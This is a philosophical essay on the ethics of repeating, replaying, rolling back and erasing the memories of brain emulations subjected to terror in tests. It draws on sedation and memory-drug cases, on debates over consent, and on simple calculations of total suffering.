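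Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification Bostrom could find. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap one small part after another until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would never seem to cross the table, yet you would end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where *you* are, and that there were two streams of experience throughout, however one describes the move.

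Counting experiences can still be difficult when two computations share hardware. Bostrom describes a computer in which each basic component has a duplicate and the signals from each pair merge before reaching the next pair. The computer runs the mind only once, because no part that could support an experience works independently. As the separated stretches of circuit grow longer, a second stream of experience begins to appear. So engineers who double each component for reliability would not necessarily double a variant's terror. Ten consecutive runs don't raise this difficulty, since each is a complete computation.

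Kent is less sure that repetition adds anything. He imagines that scientists can save a dying 21-year-old, Alice, by emulating her in a closed world that affects nobody outside. They could run the same life many times or use the capacity for many different people. Repeating Alice would probably take fewer resources. According to *replication futility*, the repeats add no value. According to *replication inferiority*, they add less than new people would. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion Alices would be less interesting, and a less good thing to have created, than a billion different people. He also suspects he'd feel little gratitude if someone promised to repeat a good future year of his life exactly. He points out that one can hold this view and still accept that every repeat contains real experiences.

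These intuitions concern good lives, and they don't transfer easily to terror. A world of identical lives may be less interesting, but lack of variety isn't what people object to in suffering. Kent also suggests that repeating Alice may seem worse because it gives her many lives and other people none. With suffering, the unfairness is to the individual who is repeated, because ten ordeals for one individual look worse than one ordeal each for ten. Kent notes that Alice can't tire of her life as people tire of oranges, because in each run she remembers none of the others. For the same reason, the variant can't get used to its terror.

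Nearly identical runs also pose a problem for replication futility. Suppose one spot in the variant's field of vision is briefly a different shade in the second run. Kent argues that such a slight change can't matter much, so if identical runs add nothing, nearly identical ones add almost nothing. But then we would also have to discount a long series of slightly different runs, even though each contained hours of terror. A defender of futility has to say either that one odd spot turns a harmless repeat into a full ordeal, or that the engineers may largely ignore new suffering because it resembles the old. Kent himself warns against using similarity to devalue the lives of existing people.

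Duplication avoids this choice and seems the better view, though neither side has a proof. The engineers can allow for their doubt. If they think there is only a 20 per cent chance that identical runs add up, the expected total for ten runs is

0.2 × 260 + 0.8 × 26 ≈ 73

That is nearly three times the suffering of a single run. They would have to be almost certain of Unification to assume that the other nine runs add no suffering.

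### Running the terror again or replaying it

Engineers would seldom learn much from an identical run, since it produces the same results as the first. They might still want one in order to examine something they had failed to record. A forum post called *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* asks how far such a repeat can differ from the original before it stops being torture. It describes five cases:

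- **A.** Somebody kidnaps John Smith, tortures him, and restores his mind and body as if nothing had happened.
- **B.** A computer repeatedly simulates his brain during ten seconds of torture.
- **C.** The computer has saved every step of that simulation and now loads the steps into memory one after another, without calculating them.
- **D.** The same as C, but the saved steps are encrypted, and nobody has the key.
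- **E.** The same as D, but with a key as long as the data, so that without the key the contents are indistinguishable from random numbers.

The person who posted the puzzle assumes that A is wrong even though it leaves no trace, and sees no moral difference between neurons and a computer that simulates them. But E amounts to writing random numbers to memory, which can't hurt anyone. The wrong must disappear somewhere between B and E, yet each step looks like only a change of format.

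Several participants drew the line between B and C, reasoning that calculating the torture causes the suffering, while loading saved states only moves data. One participant was confident that calculating the same states again would make John go through the torture again, and was inclined to add the two experiences together, but admitted to conflicting intuitions about identical repeats. Others doubted that the line is so sharp, because a program could look up some results in stored tables and calculate the rest, and it is hard to say how much it must calculate before anyone suffers.

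Drawing the line at C also faces a deeper objection. A calculation differs from a recording in that different inputs would have changed what it did. Bostrom thinks that something like this capacity is crucial to telling one mind from two. But one reply cites the paper *Counterfactuals Can't Count* to argue that two programs could then perform exactly the same steps and have different experiences, merely because one contained extra code that never ran. Some participants concluded that the problem is the idea that computation produces experience at all. If they are right, the variant may never have suffered.

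For engineers who assume that the variant suffered, replaying a recording is much safer than running the snapshot again, but it takes far more storage. By the puzzle's estimate, storing one byte for each of the brain's 120 trillion or so connections would take 120 terabytes, and saving this every millisecond would take 120 petabytes a second. A full recording of the variant's two hours of terror would need about 864 exabytes, roughly seven million times as much as a single snapshot. Engineers short of storage might keep only the snapshot and a list of inputs, and recreate the run whenever they had a question about it. If Duplication is true, they would terrify a variant each time. They could avoid this by deciding before the run which signals they will need and recording only those.

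## New harms and wrongs that erasure can bring

Suppose the engineers delete the terrified variant's memory of its run to spare it flashbacks. Even if this prevents the flashbacks, it may harm the variant in other ways. The variant no longer knows what happened to it, so it can't complain about the run or draw on the experience when the engineers ask it to do another. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about similar harms to people since the early 2000s, when researchers began testing whether propranolol could weaken traumatic memories.

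### A right to forget

In 2003, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, published a largely sceptical report on drugs that dampen memories. *Therapeutic Forgetting* (Kolber 2006) lists five worries that Council members had. The drugs might discourage people from coming to terms with trauma, tamper with their identities, make their lives less genuine, lead them to forget things they have a duty to remember, and harden them to other people's pain.

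One of the Council's examples is a person who sees a murder and immediately takes a drug so that the memory won't haunt them. The witness still knows the facts but may come to see the murder as more tolerable than it was, because people judge past events partly by how they feel when they remember them. Partial erasure could affect the variant in the same way. If the engineers removed the fear and left the facts, the variant might sincerely tell an investigator that the run hadn't been so bad, which would be more misleading than having nothing to report.

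Kolber, a law professor, thinks these worries don't justify broad restrictions. He argues that many of them rest on an unjustified preference for people's natural mental abilities. He thinks people's deeply personal interest in controlling their own minds gives them a "freedom of memory" that includes a limited right to forget. He quotes people who would use that right differently. A mother whose two teenage sons died after a speeding patrol car hit the family's car wrote that she had needed every detail for the manslaughter trial and for her own well-being. Someone with severe post-traumatic stress disorder wrote that they would sell their soul to be rid of their flashbacks.

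Racine and Affleck (2016), in *Changing Memories*, also hold that ethical concerns should not override patients' decisions about memory-altering treatments. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, would leave the choice to the individual unless it harms others, harms the individual in certain ways, or conflicts with a duty to keep the memory.

These arguments all support letting people decide about their own memories. They support deleting a variant's memory of the terror if it asks the engineers to, but not if the engineers do it without asking, because freedom of memory presumably includes the freedom to keep a memory.

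Erasing a memory may harm even someone who chooses the erasure. In a 2006 essay on the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company removes people's memories of failed relationships, Christopher Grau argued that this harm can't be understood entirely in terms of what people consciously experience. He drew on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want more than pleasant experiences. Similarly, an emulation that wrongly believed the engineers had always treated it well might be content but worse off for being mistaken.

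Someone who thinks only experiences matter would disagree. The argument that forgotten suffering counts in full doesn't settle this, since suffering could be bad only because of how it feels, and ignorance could be bad for another reason.

*Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler, 2022) discusses a related concern, that erasure conflicts with the value of being truthful about one's life. Engineers could address much of this concern by deleting the memory and then telling the variant what they had done. The variant would know about its terror from other people's accounts, as people know about their own births. It might find the account upsetting, but probably less so than flashbacks.

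### The biopsy patient who never found out

Glannon's case of the biopsy patient who received propofol shows how doctors can come to erase a memory without asking the patient. The surgeon, Scott Haig, described the case in Time (2007). His patient, whom he calls Ellen, had a fast-growing lump on her collarbone, but the anaesthetic worried her most. She refused general anaesthesia but agreed to have an anaesthetist in the room and to accept "some sedation" if the doctors thought it necessary.

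Haig removed a piece of bone under local anaesthetic and stitched the wound while the pathologist examined the sample. The pathologist then called over a faulty intercom and couldn't hear Haig telling him to use the phone. Ellen heard him say that it was a really bad cancer. She shrieked and cried out about her children. The anaesthetist immediately injected propofol, which put her to sleep.

Ellen woke up happy ten minutes later, unaware that she had slept. Haig told her the procedure had gone smoothly and they would have to wait for the final results. He gave her the diagnosis only after he had brought in cancer specialists and prepared her for it. She died of the cancer about six years later. Haig never told her about the intercom, and he wrote that he was still not sure this was right. He had praised the anaesthetist at the time, but the nurses had looked at both of them accusingly.

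Glannon thinks the anaesthetist was justified because nobody had foreseen the remark, Ellen was probably too upset to make an informed decision, and the drug had to act before the memory consolidated, which left no time to ask her. He treats whether anyone had to tell her afterwards as a separate question. But a 2014 commentary in MJA InSight+ called such an act troubling even when the intention is clearly benign, and warned of abuse if the memory was of an insult or an assault.

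Ellen had agreed to sedation if it was needed, and she was panicking, but nothing in Haig's account suggests that she had agreed to lose a memory. The propofol also hid a mistake by the people treating her. The anaesthetist evidently acted out of kindness, but a team that wanted to avoid a complaint could have given the same drug and offered the same explanation.

Glannon's reasons apply less well to the terrified variant, where only the concern about a frightened subject's judgement still holds. Engineers who test an edit they don't fully understand can foresee that something may go wrong, even if they can't foresee what. They can pause the variant, which stops its fear, and spend a week consulting someone independent. They also don't have to act before the memory consolidates, because they can remove it from a saved file at any time.

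Haig also eventually told Ellen about the cancer, which was what she most needed to know. A variant would never learn the equivalent fact if its engineers erased its memory and said nothing. Kolber (2014), in *The limited right to alter memory*, describes waking during surgery as a rare opportunity to erase a memory with "limited downside". That seems right for many patients, who may never need another operation. But a variant may need its memory to decide whether to let the same engineers edit it again.

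### Consent before, during and after a run

Agreeing to an experiment is different from agreeing to forget it. Sandberg's volunteer agrees to both in advance, but someone could accept a risk of terror and still want to remember whatever happened. The engineers could ask about erasure at several points:

| When they ask | What the subject knows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | What the engineers expect to happen | It doesn't know how the terror will feel |
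| During the run | How the terror feels | It may be unable to think about anything except stopping |
| After the run, before erasure | How the whole run felt | It may still be too frightened to weigh the options |
| After erasure | What the engineers tell it | Its approval comes too late to be consent |

Glannon suggests asking patients before surgery whether they would want a memory-blocking drug if they woke up during the operation. Engineers could ask an emulation a similar question before they copy and edit it. If they save the snapshot after it answers, both the variant and any restored copy will remember the answer.

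However, the variant might change its mind. Glannon's *The Neuroethics of Memory* discusses the problem of *precedent autonomy* in people with dementia, who may not remember wishes about their care that they expressed while competent. Some philosophers think those earlier wishes should still bind their doctors. That argument is weaker for a variant that remembers what it agreed to and can explain why it now disagrees. It knows how the terror felt, which the emulation that consented did not.

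A variant's plea to stop is easier to interpret than a choice about what to remember, because withdrawing from an experiment takes less thought. Researchers also normally let human volunteers withdraw at any time. A plea to stop should therefore end the run, even if the variant is too frightened to decide about its memory.

Once the run has stopped, the variant could consider erasure, but its fear may still affect its judgement. Glannon describes a similar difficulty in a hypothetical trial of a drug to erase a traumatic memory, where the patient's overactive fear might impair her ability to weigh the risks. He suggests judging her capacity from both brain measurements and behaviour, and engineers could do the same for a variant. They could also calm it before asking whether it wants erasure, though they would have to avoid adjusting its mood to get the answer they wanted.

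Bradley and Saad raise further problems with consent from a mind that its makers can reshape. A company can't get Emma's consent to the process that first makes her able and willing to consent. Her consent also wouldn't be informed if the tests depended on deceiving her. After agreeing, she might change so much that the agreement no longer reflected what she wanted. Bradley and Saad also think the evidence of consent should be stronger when a procedure is harmful and mainly benefits others, as with somebody who offers a kidney to a stranger.

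### Refusals that a rollback removes

Suppose the variant says after its run that it never wants to do this again. The engineers roll back to the snapshot and ask the restored emulation to do another run, and it agrees because it doesn't know what the last one was like. They could do this after every run. If the computer is deterministic and they use the same words each time, the emulation will give the same answer for the same reasons, so ten agreements are no better evidence of consent than one.

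Rollback could also let the engineers repeat a request until the emulation agreed. After each refusal, they could restore the snapshot and try a friendlier tone, a larger reward or a vaguer description of the risks. If the emulation refused nineteen times and then accepted, the record of the last run would show it agreeing freely to its first request, and the emulation would believe this too. Anyone who reviewed the experiment would need to see the nineteen refusals.

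To make a refusal count, the engineers would have to tell the restored emulation how earlier runs went and whether the variants wanted to repeat them. A variant could also leave the restored emulation a message, much as Parfit had to leave himself a letter on the night he took sleeping pills. These accounts wouldn't convey how the terror felt, but memory can mislead too. Most students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial that contained more discomfort. An emulation with an accurate log and a message from the last variant might decide better than one that relied on memory alone.

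Erasure can also remove the beliefs behind a refusal. Bradley and Saad count the systematic removal of Emma's thoughts as part of her wrongful brainwashing, though they don't list memory erasure as a separate wrong. When she starts to believe it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief so that she won't fight back. Engineers who deleted the variant's memory might likewise delete its conclusion that they had been careless. That conclusion might well be true, and they would have an interest in removing it.

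### Lost complaints and lost evidence

A patient in Virginia won a lawsuit over his treatment under sedation only because he had recorded it by accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anesthesiologist’s mocking of sedated patient proves to be a $500,000 mistake* (2015), he expected to be too groggy after a colonoscopy to remember the doctor's instructions, so he set his phone to record them. It also recorded the anaesthetist insulting him during the procedure, laughing at a rash and falsely suggesting that he had syphilis or tuberculosis. A jury awarded him $200,000 for malpractice, $100,000 for defamation and $200,000 in punitive damages.

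The staff also planned to take advantage of his sedation. Complex's *What Anesthesia Can Tell Us About Our Own Vulnerability* (2015) reports that the doctor told an assistant to say that he had already spoken to the patient, who must have forgotten because of the drugs. A patient who expects gaps in his memory has little reason to doubt such a story. An emulation that knew its operators sometimes rolled it back would also have little reason to doubt false claims about what it had forgotten.

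In CBS News' *Patient sues anesthesiologist who mocked him while sedated*, the patient was unconscious during the procedure, so he had no memory of it to lose. But he was in much the same position as somebody who had forgotten, because he couldn't complain about something he didn't know had happened. The anaesthetist's lawyer argued that the recording should be excluded because the patient wasn't a party to the conversation, but the judge allowed the recording.

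Finding out made the patient miserable. He lost sleep, and a doctor prescribed him medication for anxiety. It may therefore sometimes be kinder not to tell a variant about its forgotten terror, but anyone who mistreated a sedated patient could defend their silence the same way. The engineers have an interest in the decision, so someone else should make it, or the emulation should say in advance whether it would want to know.

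Glannon mentions a Toronto anaesthetist convicted of sexually assaulting 21 women under conscious sedation. He points out that accurate recall and a just outcome are more likely when several patients report the same doctor. If an emulation were mistreated in 21 runs and rolled back after each one, there might be no witness. An emulation also has no phone with which to record what happens to it. If the engineers control the only log, they control the only evidence against them, so an outside body would need to hold a copy that they couldn't alter.

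A victim's wish to forget can conflict with other people's need for evidence. Kolber notes that someone who hastily erased the memory of an assault might impede the attacker's prosecution. Glannon describes a conflict between the victim's right to remove a source of continuing harm and the public's interest in preventing further crimes. In his 2014 article, he leaves the choice to the patient, partly because traumatic memories can be inaccurate and keeping one wouldn't guarantee a just verdict.

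For an emulation, engineers should often be able to do both. They could give investigators the log and a copy of the stored memory, then delete the memory from the variant. The copy wouldn't suffer as long as nobody ran it. Gizmodo's *Why We Need Memory-Altering Drugs* quotes Kolber on a similar human case, in which a rescue worker has already told experts and victims' families everything he can and now wants to be rid of his traumatic memories. Once he has passed on the information, there is much less reason for him to keep suffering.

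Gizmodo also raises the possibility that employers will one day add a clause to non-disclosure agreements requiring workers to take a memory-altering drug. Employers could enforce a similar requirement far more easily on emulations. A company could make its emulated workers accept a rollback after every job, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and they would not remember any mistreatment to report.

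Erasure could also reduce what the engineers have to pay. Kolber discusses how memory drugs might affect damages for emotional distress. If a court compensated the variant only for its distress after the run, engineers who deleted the memory would owe less, even though the terror had been just as bad. The court could avoid this by also compensating the variant for its terror during the run.

### Making up for it later

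Engineers might hope to justify the terror by giving the variant a pleasant life afterwards. Bradley and Saad call this defence the offsetting proposal, after Schwitzgebel's term "hedonic offsetting". They consider it on behalf of Emma's makers, who could claim that her life is good on balance, that she couldn't have existed without the safety tests, and that they will give her enough pleasure to outweigh the suffering.

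Schwitzgebel imagines that he once supported a large pay rise for a colleague, which she wouldn't have received otherwise. This doesn't entitle him to steal $1,000 from her, even if she is still better off overall for having known him. Compensating her afterwards doesn't undo the wrong either. Similarly, the calm weeks after an erasure may be good for the variant, and the engineers may owe it those weeks, but they don't make the reckless edit acceptable.

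Bradley and Saad acknowledge that their view conflicts with a simple form of utilitarianism, on which an act wrongs Emma only if it causes her more suffering than happiness. They regard this as a reason to reject the theory. A utilitarian could reply that the engineers should have given the variant the pleasant life without the terror if they could, so the pleasure justifies the terror only if they couldn't.

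Bradley and Saad also argue that offsetting doesn't work across lives. If somebody steals from you, they can't make up for it with a generous gift to a stranger. So if the emulation restored by rollback is a different individual from the terrified variant, its happy life can't make up for what the variant suffered.

They doubt that companies would provide much compensation in any case. They compare offsetting to free-range farming, which gives animals a happy life before killing them. Many people buy cheaper meat from animals that had no such life, and buyers of emulated labour might also choose the cheaper option.

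### When easy erasure leads to more runs

The effect of erasure on the total amount of suffering depends on what the engineers do next. Let D be the felt suffering in each run and A the later suffering it causes. Let r be the share of A that survives erasure, for example as a conditioned fear, and C the harm that the erasure itself adds, such as distress at finding a gap in one's memory. Then

suffering per run without erasure = D + A

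suffering per run with erasure = D + rA + C

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 60, A is 40, r is 0.25 and C is 5. Without erasure, each run causes 60 + 40 = 100 units of suffering. With erasure, it causes 60 + 10 + 5 = 75. Erasure reduces the suffering from a single run whenever it removes more than it adds, that is, when (1 − r)A > C. Here it removes 30 units and adds 5.

Easy erasure may also lead the engineers to do more runs:

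| | Runs | Suffering per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Erasure, same number of runs | 10 | 75 | 750 |
| Erasure, three more runs | 13 | 75 | 975 |
| Erasure, four more runs | 14 | 75 | 1,050 |

Erasure makes the total worse if it increases the number of runs by more than a third, because 100 divided by 75 is 1⅓. Even a perfect erasure, with r and C both at zero, would leave 60 points in each run, and 17 such runs would contain 1,020. (These totals assume that suffering adds up across runs, which some philosophers dispute.)

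The engineers might also tolerate more distress during each run if they expected to erase the memory afterward. With these numbers, a rise in D from 60 to 85 would cancel the whole benefit of erasure.

Nobody can yet measure whether erasure makes engineers more willing to repeat painful runs, but there are reasons to expect it. A subject that has forgotten the last run won't refuse the next one, complain about it or need time to recover, and the engineers will be talking to somebody who seems fine. The Council's worry that memory drugs could harden people to the suffering of others applies here, and Davidson has said that doctors who see distress under sedation rely on most patients forgetting it. But an experiment with a fixed plan might need ten runs whether or not the engineers erase anything. Engineers could guard against the temptation to add runs by setting a limit before the first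 one and asking an outside reviewer to enforce it.

### Variants that will not run again

The sum also changes if the engineers stop the variant and never restart it. A stored file has no flashbacks, so A is close to zero, and the harm from each run is about 60 with or without erasure. If there is a one in ten chance that someone will restart the variant, the expected later suffering is 4, and erasure would reduce this to 1.5, including any harm that erasure itself might add.

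The same applies to a rollback, since stopping the variant already prevents its later suffering. The 40 points count as a reduction only if the variant would otherwise have gone on living with its memories.

If a variant is unlikely to run again, deleting its memory may mainly destroy evidence. The engineers would usually do better to keep the file, give an outside body control over it, and make sure nobody runs it by accident.

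### Stopping the run early

None of these methods reduces D, which is the largest number in the sum. Stopping the run early does. Suppose the 60 points of terror build up evenly, and the engineers stop halfway. To be cautious, suppose also that the shorter run causes just as much later suffering as the full one:

| | Felt suffering | Later suffering | Harm added by erasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
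| Full run, no erasure | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Full run, then erasure | 60 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Stopped halfway, no erasure | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Stopped halfway, then erasure | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |

Stopping halfway reduces the total harm slightly more than erasure does, and the variant keeps its memory, its evidence and its ability to refuse. If the variant wants to forget, stopping halfway and then erasing the memory is better still.

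The advantage would disappear if the engineers made up for the lost time with extra runs. Twenty half-length runs followed by erasure would contain 900 points of suffering, compared with 750 for ten full-length runs. But if the engineers were testing whether an edit was safe, they already know from the variant's terror that it isn't. They can look for the cause in the recording without running the variant again.

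Before the run begins, the engineers would need to set up a way to stop it early. At the pace of Emma's last tests, a variant could go through an hour of terror before anyone saw a warning, so the computer would have to stop the run automatically when distress passed a set level. The variant should also be able to stop the run itself, in case the monitor misses a kind of distress that the edit has changed. A low threshold would end some harmless runs early and waste some computer time.
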